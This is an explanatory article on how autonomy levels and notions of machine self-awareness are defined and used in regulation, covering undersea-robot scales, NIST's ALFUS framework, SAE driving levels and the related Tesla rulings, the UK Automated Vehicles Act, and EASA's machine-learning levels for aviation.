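# Self-awareness and levels of autonomy in AI assessment and regulation

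## What autonomy, context-awareness and self-modelling mean

A level of autonomy is a named step on a scale that sorts machines by how they and people share tasks and authority. The best-known early scale, from 1978, was for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Regulators and standards bodies now use scales descended from it for cars, aircraft, ships and AI software. A few official texts now also mention "self-reasoning" or "self-awareness", words from philosophy and psychology that have no settled engineering meaning. A machine that acts more independently is not necessarily more aware of its surroundings or of itself, though it is easy to assume so.

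A driverless shuttle that carries passengers between two airport terminals on its own fenced track is largely autonomous. It leaves on a timetable, stops at fixed marks and opens its doors without anyone approving these actions. But it is hardly context-aware. A sensor reopens the doors if they close on a suitcase, but otherwise the shuttle does the same thing whatever happens around it, because the fence keeps the surroundings simple. Whether it is self-aware depends on the definition used. Its computer measures brake pressure and takes the shuttle out of service when the reading is low, which is a kind of monitoring, but it holds no description of what the shuttle is or can do.

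If the shuttle moves to a service road with baggage tractors and people on foot, it needs far more context-awareness than before. If a remote operator must also approve every departure and detour, it has less autonomy. Software that uses the shuttle's own past stops to estimate its stopping distance on wet tarmac with a full load would give it a simple model of itself, but no more autonomy, because the operator would still approve every departure.

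### The basic terms

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing, approving or watching each action. A door that closes when an attendant presses a button is automated but has almost no autonomy.

Even with that definition, people can mean different things when they call a system highly autonomous. They may mean its permitted autonomy, which is what its developer, its owner or the law allows it to do without asking. They may mean its autonomous capability, which is what it can complete without help, whether or not the rules allow it. Or they may mean its autonomy in use, which is how independently it acts once deployed. The service-road shuttle, for example, might be able to depart safely unaided even though its permit forbids it. If the remote operator approves four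 hundred departures a day without checking them, the shuttle's autonomy in use is much higher than its permitted autonomy.

Official definitions differ from this one and from each other. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) as a capability that lets an action be "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". This counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous, so it does not distinguish automation from autonomy. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), a briefing to industry on the Defense Department's plans, repeats the definition almost word for word. The definition suits control software whose limits an engineer has written down, but it is harder to apply to a system that learned much of its behaviour from data, because nobody can point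 to the line of code that sets the boundary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a more demanding definition through workshops on unmanned vehicles that began in 2003. The terminology volume of its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve goals assigned by an operator or another system. A system operates autonomously if it accomplishes its mission "with or without further human-robot interaction". A vehicle that requests help during its mission can therefore still qualify, though the requests lower its score for independence. Neither definition requires a machine to choose its own purposes, which is closer to what moral philosophers mean by autonomy.

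Context-awareness is the ability to detect features of the surroundings and adjust behaviour to them. The nearest entry in the NIST vocabulary is "Adapt to Conditions", which covers a vehicle that can no longer continue its original mission because something has changed. The vehicle may work out a new plan on board, or it may hover or stop until an operator tells it what to do. A vehicle can therefore show context-awareness by detecting when it should hand the decision to a person.

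A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own body, abilities, states or behaviour that the system uses to predict or choose. A serial number in the shuttle's memory represents the shuttle, but it is not a self-model if no decision draws on it. A system can also respond to its surroundings without any such representation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes "reactive" agents, an old design in which fixed rules connect a condition to an action and the agent has no internal representation even of its environment. The drawback, according to the paper, is that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations that its designers considered beforehand. The paper also treats interaction with the environment and autonomy as separate dimensions of an agent, each with its own measurements, and they should be kept separate for the two shuttles as well.

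### Four senses of self-awareness

"Self-awareness" is an umbrella word. Four quite different properties shelter under it, and a test for one may reveal nothing about the others.

Self-monitoring is the least demanding form of self-awareness. A system measures some of its own states and reacts to them, as the shuttle does with its brake pressure. NIST's vocabulary defines "Built-in Test" as equipment or software inside a working component that checks the component's circuits or the sequence of its operations. Self-monitoring is easy to test by disconnecting a sensor or draining a battery and seeing whether the system registers the fault. The Defense Science Board listed fault detection and vehicle health management among technologies that laboratories had proved well by 2012 but the military underused. A law that defined "self-awareness" as self-monitoring alone would cover a great many ordinary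 machines.

Self-modelling requires more, because the system must represent something about itself and use that representation. Suppose an engineer loads the shuttle with sandbags. If the shuttle has a weight sensor and a model of its own braking, its estimate of stopping distance should increase before it has tried to stop. A shuttle with only the rule "drive slowly when the road is wet" will not make this correction. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a system has a self-model, since a programmer could have produced the same driving by supplying a table of safe speeds for every load. Engineers have much better evidence that the system relies on a self-model if they can find the representation, alter it and watch the decisions change to match.

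A self-report is accurate when what the system states about itself is true. One can check it against an independent record, as when the screen shows brake pads at 60 per cent and a mechanic measures them. Checking is harder for systems that produce language. A program can correctly state which company built it just by repeating its training text or instructions. Researchers who test language models for "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what they are and of the circumstances they are in, have to design their tests to account for this. Self-report and self-modelling can also occur without each other. The shuttle that predicts its own stopping distance may have no way to report it, and a program might recite its limitations perfectly without this affecting what it does.

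The remaining sense is conscious experience of oneself, which means that there is something it is like for the system to be that system. There is no agreed test for this. Findings about a system's behaviour or internal structure can count for or against it only under some theory of consciousness, and the theories disagree about which findings count. A system's claim to have experiences is weak evidence if the system learned to write from human authors, because they often make such claims. It would be a mistake to treat a good result on any of the other three tests as partly establishing conscious experience.

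### Where numbered levels come from

The numbered scale comes from research on undersea robots. In the 1970s nobody could build a completely autonomous one, so the practical problem was how much computer help to give a person controlling a distant vehicle and its mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a decision between the person and the computer. At step 1 the person does all the thinking. At step 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At step 6 it selects an action and gives the person time to stop it. At step 7 it does the whole job and then has to report what it did. At step 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

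The scale describes permitted autonomy and is a poor guide to capability. The same program could run at steps 5, 6 and 7, with a change only in who must consent and when. Above step 7, the steps differ largely in what the person is told. A very crude device can run at step 10, though it would be rash to set it up that way.

A single number also cannot show that a system is more autonomous in some functions than in others. Without help, the service-road shuttle scans the road continuously and identifies the object ahead as a parked tractor. But it must ask the remote operator whether to go round, and after the operator agrees it steers itself. None of the ten steps describes all of this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses the problem by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding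 what to do, and carrying out the action. Each gets its own position between fully manual and fully automatic. The shuttle scores high on acquisition, analysis and action, and low on decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far, and they insisted that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A designer who automates a function should therefore consider the operator's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether the operator becomes complacent or loses skills. On this view, high automation of analysis may be harmless, but high automation of decisions may not be when errors have serious consequences and the machine is not very reliable. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published descriptions of levels more seriously than anyone expected.

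Both schemes leave out the difficulty of the job. The fenced shuttle and a robot that picks its way through a collapsed building might each work for an hour without help, and no one would think the two achievements equal. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) makes the point with a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle and does not for that reason have a high level of autonomy. The framework therefore has three axes:

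- Mission complexity rises with tight time limits, demands for precision, the need to coordinate with others, the presence of adversaries, and uncertainty about what the system needs to know.
- Environmental complexity rises with difficult terrain, bad weather or light, interference with signals, and surroundings that change for reasons other than the system's own actions. Satellite positioning or markers on the ground lower it.
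- Human independence rises as the system senses and understands more of its situation and produces more of its own plan, especially the high-level parts.

Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed measurements, such as the share of a mission that on-board processors plan and carry out. One could also average the three axis scores into a single figure, but NIST thought the result would probably be too simple to convey what a system can do. For example, with invented scores of 9 out of 10 for independence, 2 for mission and 1 for environment, the fenced shuttle would average 4 if the axes had equal weights. The rescue robot would also average 4 with scores of 2, 5 and 5. The average would not help anyone decide which of them may work near the public, or what to test beforehand.

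By 2007 the group had renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". The framework kept the older term only for the independence axis, and NIST conceded that how to measure the abilities behind that axis remained an open issue. NIST also postulated, without a test, that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between what the mission requires and what the system can do, on any of the axes. This implies that a capable machine with a job beyond its abilities can be riskier than a simple machine with a simple job. The idea may be more useful to a regulator than the framework's scores.

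### The case against levels, and a regulator's reply

By 2012 the military services had spent years on such scales. *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, observed that "autonomous robot" might make one person think of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and another of the Terminator, and that different writers' proposed levels rarely agreed. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Defense Department had paid for, found them not particularly helpful to designers, and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

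A single level of autonomy may not describe a vehicle accurately, because the vehicle can be at several levels at once and at different ones an hour later. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each may divide the work differently between person and computer. The task force also thought that levels wrongly imply discrete grades of machine intelligence. It blamed a misreading of Sheridan, whose taxonomy gave people a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given time during a mission. Later planners treated the taxonomy as a series of steps, each harder to build than the last.

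A programme manager working to a scale of autonomy levels will fund whatever computer function is needed to reach the next level, and will pay less attention to whether operators and machine work well together. The Board blamed this habit for brittle designs, which performed well in expected conditions, failed in others, and needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It also complained that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of machines out of control. In its view, "there exist no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

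The Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They should ask which functions are assigned to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They should also ask how that allocation changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. Finally, they should make trade-offs explicit, such as that between the best performance in situations they understand and resilience in other situations.

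This is persuasive advice for designers, although it rests on the task force's reading of programmes and research rather than on a comparison of projects that used levels with projects that did not. The Board also wanted the military to use more autonomy and regarded commanders' distrust as an obstacle. A safety regulator does not share that aim and may think some of the distrust is justified.

A regulator must also decide something the Board did not have to consider, which is whether a product it has never seen needs a permit, a test or a human supervisor before any accident has happened. One reason for defining levels, according to RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on robotics, is that different regulations might apply to different levels. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite the driving levels of SAE, an engineering standards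 body, as a scale that has served as a basis for regulation and industry practice. A threshold can be useful even though autonomy is a continuum, since the law already sets limits on other continuous quantities, such as speed and blood alcohol.

ARC sorts AI agents, programs that plan and take actions through software tools, into three tiers of risk. The assessor chooses one of five levels of autonomy according to the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. The lowest two levels correspond to low risk, the middle two to medium and the top one to high. The assessor also scores the agent on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is. Either the top autonomy level or a high score on any one dimension is enough to put an agent in the high-risk tier, so an agent under close human direction still belongs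 there if it can do irreversible damage.

This arrangement meets only part of the Board's complaint. The level no longer has to summarise the whole system, but an agent may search files freely and yet need approval for every payment, and the assessor must still choose one level for the two functions together. The Board seems right that a level means little unless it comes with a named function and the operating conditions, the circumstances in which the system is designed to work. That is a reason to write the rule more carefully, but the regulator still needs a rule.

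Whatever the scale, four questions bring out what a label does in practice:

- What does the label sort? It may apply to a whole machine, to one function, to a system together with its operating conditions, or to what a system may do as opposed to what it can do.
- Who assigns it? In ARC the organisation that built the agent can classify it, and such an organisation has an interest in a low tier. Elsewhere it might be an outside tester or a public authority.
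- What evidence could overturn it? Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, its tools or its setting change. Records from use could also do it, for instance logs which show that the person who must approve each action approves all of them within a second.
- What duty follows? For ARC's lowest tier the recommended controls include documentation and audit logs. The middle tier adds such things as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the top tier calls for validation by a third party.

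## Cars: the SAE levels and the British legal test

Most writing about driverless cars, in laws as well as magazines, uses six levels that the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in January 2014 as J3016. SAE prepared the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The levels, like the ten-step scale for undersea robots, describe how a person and a machine divide the work, but SAE defines that work far more exactly.

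A new version of the SAE taxonomy is being prepared. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives August 2023 as the start of a revision. In September 2026, a British catalogue still listed the ISO/SAE version (2021) as current and under review.

### Five questions

SAE calls the work the "dynamic driving task". It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. Choosing the destination and the time of departure is no part of it. The thing that gets a level is a "feature", meaning one function such as automated parking. To classify a feature, one goes through five questions in order and stops at the first that settles the matter:

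1. Does the feature take over either the steering or the speed? If it takes over neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it take over both at once? If only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If the driver has to complete that part, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also cope without a person when it fails or reaches the edge of its operating conditions? If it relies on someone to take over, even sometimes, it is at Level 3.
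5. Does it work only under particular operating conditions? If so, it is at Level 4. If it can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, it is at Level 5.

A feature counts under the first question only if it does its part continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with nothing else is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of the car in front, is also at Level 0.

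The person in the driving seat has very different duties at Levels 2 and 3, though the two can feel much the same. At Level 2 the driver watches both the road and the feature, and corrects mistakes without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay "receptive", which SAE compares to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. When a Level 3 system detects a failure or nears the limits of its operating conditions, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to obvious trouble that sets off no alert, such as a burst tyre.

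A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over. It brings the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 systems can also do this when the shoulder is clear, but they remain at Level 3 because their makers cannot guarantee a safe stop every time.

The higher levels therefore require some self-monitoring. Suppose a faulty brake pulls the car to the left. At Level 2 the driver notices and corrects the drift, but at Level 4 the system has to do both and bring the car to a stop. A Level 3 system has to detect its own failures and judge when road conditions are about to exceed its limits, which takes context-awareness. SAE does not require a self-model at any level, although a system that compares the path it steered with the path the car took comes close to using one.

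### One car at four levels

SAE gives the example of one car with four features, each at a different level. The table lists typical operating conditions for such features.

| Feature | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over on failure | Operating conditions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | System controls speed, driver steers | Driver | Driver | Faster roads | 1 |
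| Highway assistance | System | Driver | Driver | Motorways | 2 |
| Traffic-jam driving | System | System | Person in the driving seat, on request | Dense, slow motorway traffic | 3 |
| Valet parking | System | System | System | A designated car park | 4 |

The owner may use all four features on one trip to work. She is the driver until she reaches the jam, where she becomes what SAE calls the fallback-ready user, and she is the driver again when the traffic clears. At the car park she gets out and takes no further part in the driving. The features may share most of their hardware and software, but only one of these divisions of work between her and the car applies at any moment.

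SAE levels apply to a car's automation features, so the car itself has no level. SAE recommends phrases such as "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system, its collective name for systems at Levels 3 to 5. Assigning levels to features also addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a vehicle can be at several levels at once.

### Where popular use goes wrong

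SAE objects to nearly every part of the popular account of its levels, in which cars advance from one level to the next and those at the top are "autonomous".

SAE lists "autonomous" as a term to avoid, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Robotics researchers long used the word for systems that had the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later used it more broadly, until it meant little more than "automated". A car that depends on outside equipment for important data is not self-sufficient, and SAE would call it cooperative. In law, autonomy means self-government, which no driving system has, because these systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Usage is also inconsistent. Some people use the word only for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have defined it as roughly Level 3 and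 above.

These are good reasons for care, but not all of them count against autonomy in the sense of acting without a person directing you. A robotaxi that relies on a distant map server is not self-sufficient, but it may carry passengers all day with nobody directing it.

SAE also says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns them, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. For example, a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car might both drive the same route for a year without a fault. They differ in whether the maker expects the person inside to take over when something goes wrong. Finding that out requires reading the design documents and the owner's manual.

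Poor performance therefore does not change a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 if it meets a road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even if a safety driver supervises all of its road tests. Very little that happens on the road can prove a label wrong, but SAE allows one exception. If a supposed Level 4 feature occasionally relies on a remote person to take over, an observer who knows this may fairly say that it is at Level 3.

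The SAE levels have an order, but it is not one of merit or difficulty. The five questions are cumulative, and SAE describes its categories as allowing a step-wise progression. According to SAE, though, the numbers are only names, Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and there is no Level 2.5.

How hard a feature is to build depends heavily on its operating conditions. SAE treats these as independent of the division of work, but merged the two into one scale for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses, such as the fenced shuttle between two terminals, have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore holds that, except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description gives both the level and the operating conditions, for instance "Level 4, at low speed, in designated city centres". The conditions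 are still an uncertain guide to capability, because a maker may restrict a service to one district for commercial reasons.

### When the maker's label decides the law

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and its document imposes no requirements. But the document lists settling questions of scope in laws and regulations among the levels' purposes, and legislators have used the levels this way. In *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (2021), Butcher reported SAE's case for the standard, which is that laws and regulations cite the levels and need precise language.

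A good argument for letting the maker's intent decide the level is that drivers have to know before setting off whether to watch the road. "Level 2" in effect means that they must keep watching. If the level depended on how well the feature had performed so far, a car that drove faultlessly for a month might be reclassified as Level 3, and its owner would stop watching the road just before the first mistake.

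That instruction works only if people understand it. SAE wanted its document to be useful to the media and the public as well as to engineers and lawyers. Kim (2026), in a peer-reviewed critique, accepts that the levels are useful for general classification but finds that their language does not serve non-technical readers. A buyer cannot tell from the word "partial" in Level 2's official name, "partial driving automation", that the driver must supervise all the time.

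The maker also has an interest in which level its system is given. California requires companies to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test systems on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2. Tesla places its driver-assistance features at Level 2. Autopilot accelerates, brakes and keeps the car in its lane on highways, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), and Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals on city streets. Full Self-Driving is plainly doing some of the watching and responding, but it is at Level 2 because Tesla expects the driver to do the rest.

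The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have challenged that classification. Their argument relies on SAE's remark that supervision by a test driver does not bring a Level 4 prototype down to Level 2. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly predicted that the company's cars will drive themselves completely. If the engineers are working towards that, owners who supervise today's versions resemble test drivers, and the system seems to need a permit.

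Tesla can answer that it sells a finished product that requires supervision, and that hopes for a later version do not change the design of this one. Under SAE's wording, a system's level depends on its "production design intent". For software that changes every few weeks, that wording does not make clear whether the intent is the one behind the current release or the one behind the product it may become. A regulator that adopts the levels without settling this point leaves much of the decision about a system's level to the company it regulates.

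On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in Tesla's advertising were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge, Juliet Cox, found that Tesla had misrepresented its cars' level of automation, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*. She proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days.

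Insurance Journal reported that Tesla could avoid a suspension of sales if it either stopped using the name Autopilot or confirmed to the department that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the company then dropped the name and made clear that Full Self-Driving needs a supervising driver, and that the department imposed no suspension. The product name now agrees with the label, but the case did not establish who decides a feature's level, or on what evidence.

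The courts have not done so either. In August 2026 Tesla agreed to settle a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that the plaintiffs blamed on both Autopilot and its marketing (Kang, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In October a federal appeals court ruled on procedural grounds that buyers of Full Self-Driving could no longer sue as a class, because there was no proof that every buyer had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The underlying suit continues.

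On 29 October, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims by 88 Tesla owners who understood Full Self-Driving as a promise of Level 5. The judges held that the option did not promise driving without human intervention, and that Tesla had already delivered some of its functions, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds*. The ruling is compatible with the Californian finding because a name can mislead shoppers without becoming a term of the contract.

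China's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026) adds that the standard covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. These systems must then be as safe as a qualified human driver, and makers must test them in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and tell users clearly what the systems cannot do. A 2024 version was only a recommendation. The level determines whether the standard applies, but the maker must still show that the system is safe. Stricter duties at Level 3 also give makers more reason to declare a system Level 2.

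### The British threshold

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of levels. Under section 1, a vehicle passes if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if the feature can do this safely and legally.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". SAE advises against using the words "autonomously" and "control", but Parliament used both and gave each a narrow meaning, with "control" referring only to control of the vehicle's motion.

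Two of the car's four features fail the British test. Adaptive cruise control fails because the driver steers, and highway assistance fails because its maker designed it for a driver who watches and is ready to step in. Valet parking can pass if it is safe and legal. In traffic-jam driving, the person in the seat has to respond to a request to take over but need not watch the road. SAE maintains that being receptive in this way is not monitoring, and if that is right, the feature can pass too. A lawyer might still ask whether someone who must react to a burst tyre without any alert is monitoring the vehicle.

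The definition does not limit "an individual" to people inside the car. If a company employs staff to watch live video from each vehicle, ready to brake, its vehicles are not travelling autonomously, even with nobody inside. If a remote assistant responds only when a stopped car sends a query about an obstacle, the car probably is travelling autonomously, since nobody is watching it ready to intervene immediately. The company's staffing records would be good evidence of which arrangement it uses.

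Read literally, the definition also covers a car whose driver falls asleep with highway assistance on, since the equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring. The car still fails the self-driving test, because its maker did not intend the feature to be used unmonitored and it could not drive safely that way. The official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), exclude this case by describing autonomous driving as driving without the *need* for an individual to monitor.

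Intention matters in the British test, as it does for SAE's levels, but the test also requires capability, which a maker cannot establish by declaration. Section 1 defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. When judging safety, the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the standard is at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Crash records or failed trials could therefore show that a vehicle does not pass the British test, but they would not change its SAE level.

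The assessor must also consider the location and circumstances of the intended travel, so the same car may pass on a motorway and fail in a town. This avoids merging two axes into a single number.

The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. It sets a single threshold because a criminal court has to decide, yes or no, whether the person in the driving seat is responsible for the driving. The six SAE levels help engineers describe many products, but they are a weak basis for that decision because SAE calls them technical rather than legal and manufacturers assign them to their own products.

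The Secretary of State authorises vehicles, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The "user-in-charge" is the person who is in position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, with some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. They would therefore not usually receive the speeding fine that the driver of a Level 2 car would.

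The scheme deals better with makers who overstate a system's autonomy than with those who understate it. A company that describes its system as driver assistance does not have to seek authorisation, and its customers stay responsible for the driving. The Californian argument about Full Self-Driving could therefore arise in Britain.

The test in section 1 did not come into force when the Act received royal assent in May 2024, and the official online text marks all of Part 1 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. At the time of royal assent, Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* expected self-driving vehicles on British roads as early as 2026 but noted that ministers first had to make secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services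 from spring 2026.

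## Aircraft and ships: levels that decide what evidence is required

Unlike the British test for cars, which gives a yes or a no, European aviation has a graduated scheme in which an AI system's level helps determine how much its maker must prove before the system can fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, set out the scheme in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA meant the paper to show manufacturers what approval might require, and suggested using it to set conditions for individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

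In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second proposal, due in 2026, was to fit them into the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Though detailed, the scheme still consists of guidance and proposals.

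### Who decides and who can override

The most recent official summary is a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It lists four levels, including a Level 0 that the 2024 concept paper lacked. The table combines that summary with the sub-levels and examples from the 2024 paper.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the end user | Example |
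|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No end user deals with it directly | Background analysis of sensor data |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Full | A display that detects nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Full | An assistant that recommends a diversion route |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for approach |
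| 2B | Decides and acts, and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet with one person overseeing it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | A flight with no human operator |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Up to Level 2A, the person has full authority. A 2A system may decide and act automatically, but the pilot can check each decision and intervene in each action, an arrangement EASA calls "directed".

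At level 2B, which EASA calls "supervised", the system makes some decisions with relative independence, but the pilot can still intervene in any action. The two share an understanding of the situation and can redistribute tasks as they go. In one of EASA's examples, the system controls speed during a descent, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. At 2A, the designers would have fixed any such division beforehand.

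The largest change comes at Level 3. A person overseeing twenty drones cannot follow every decision, and Level 3A does not require them to. They may override the system only where safety or security requires it, usually after an alert. At Levels 1 and 2 the person remains accountable for the operation, as now. EASA acknowledges that accountability will need to be rethought at Level 3, because the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

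The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. In the 2024 paper's overview, the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. The detailed guidance, however, allows some automatic action at Level 1 and places a system that automatically carries out a pilot's decision at 2A. Suppose an assistant suggests a radio frequency, the pilot presses "accept" and the radio retunes automatically. EASA gives validating a suggested frequency as an example of 1B, but the automatic retuning looks like 2A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which gives them a level to use but doesn't clarify the boundary.

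EASA's levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning, and classify them by their relationship with the person using them. The levels therefore cannot rank aircraft by autonomy. An airliner that lands itself with conventional software has no AI level for that function, while a machine-learning system that only highlights other traffic is at Level 1A. EASA now officially calls Level 3 "advanced automation", though parts of the 2024 paper still call it "more autonomous" and "fully autonomous" AI.

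As with the SAE levels, the maker proposes the classification, but it must justify the choice with a written account of who does what, in an application that the authority reviews. The authority could reject a claim of Level 1B by finding one situation in which the system acts on its own decision.

Applicants still have some room to influence the level their system receives. EASA adopts Parasuraman and colleagues' division of a task into four functions but warns applicants not to divide a system into very small ones, because a trivial automatic step that no pilot was meant to oversee could then raise the whole system's level. The warning is reasonable, but an applicant who describes the pilot's task broadly enough might also hide an important automatic decision.

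### A landing function, as adviser and as actor

Suppose a company builds a camera system that uses a neural network to find the runway and judge whether the aircraft is properly lined up. The advisory version is Level 1B. When the aircraft reaches decision height, the point at which the pilot must commit to landing or going around, the system recommends one of the two. The pilot makes the decision and flies the aircraft.

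In the other version, the system is connected to the flight controls. At decision height it chooses to continue and lands the aircraft, while the pilot watches and can abandon the landing at any time. EASA gives a nearly identical case as an example of Level 2A.

Both versions require much of the same evidence. The company must describe the users, their expertise and the operating conditions, such as the weather, light and runways for which it designed the system. It must assess safety and cybersecurity, and show that its training images represent the operating conditions. It keeps separate images for training, validation and final testing, so that the network is not tested on images used to develop it. It must also check how the network performs in adverse conditions, and provide records from which investigators could reconstruct what the system and pilot did.

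The advisory version also needs what EASA calls operational explainability, meaning that the pilot gets understandable information about how the system reached its result, in time to use it. A display that only outlined the runway would be at Level 1A and could rely on existing rules for cockpit design. Once the system recommends a course of action, the pilot must be able to judge whether the recommendation makes sense. At decision height, a message such as "Go around: left of centreline" might be enough. An engineer might later want a map of which pixels influenced the network, but it would not be a suitable explanation for the pilot at that point. The company must justify how detailed the explanation is and when it appears, and check that it is valid.

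When the same function begins to act, the company has to add evidence about the pilot and the system as a team:

- It must define which tasks belong to the system and which to the pilot, and make sure the pilot can tell which division is in force. Otherwise each might leave the flare, the final raising of the nose, to the other.
- The system must give the pilot feedback on the decisions it takes and the actions it carries out.
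- The pilot must be able to monitor and override every action, which means that the alerts, controls and training have to make a late go-around practical.
- The system must build a representation of the situation, and the company must show in trials with users that this matches the pilot's own understanding.
- Where procedures require someone to validate a decision, the system must ask the pilot for a cross-check. If it takes over a check that a second pilot used to make, the new procedure must work at least as well as the old one.
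- The company must consider again whether it needs a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that disconnects the network and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA expects the need for this to grow with the level.

A virtual co-pilot at 2B would need still more evidence. EASA's objectives for collaboration include proposing alternatives, accepting a rejection, and changing the division of tasks during the flight. The system should also detect poor decisions by the pilot when time is short, and alert and assist the pilot. This would be difficult to demonstrate in trials, because the company would need pilots to make bad decisions in realistic emergencies and would also have to show that the system does not interrupt good decisions. In 2024, EASA thought that 2B would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning.

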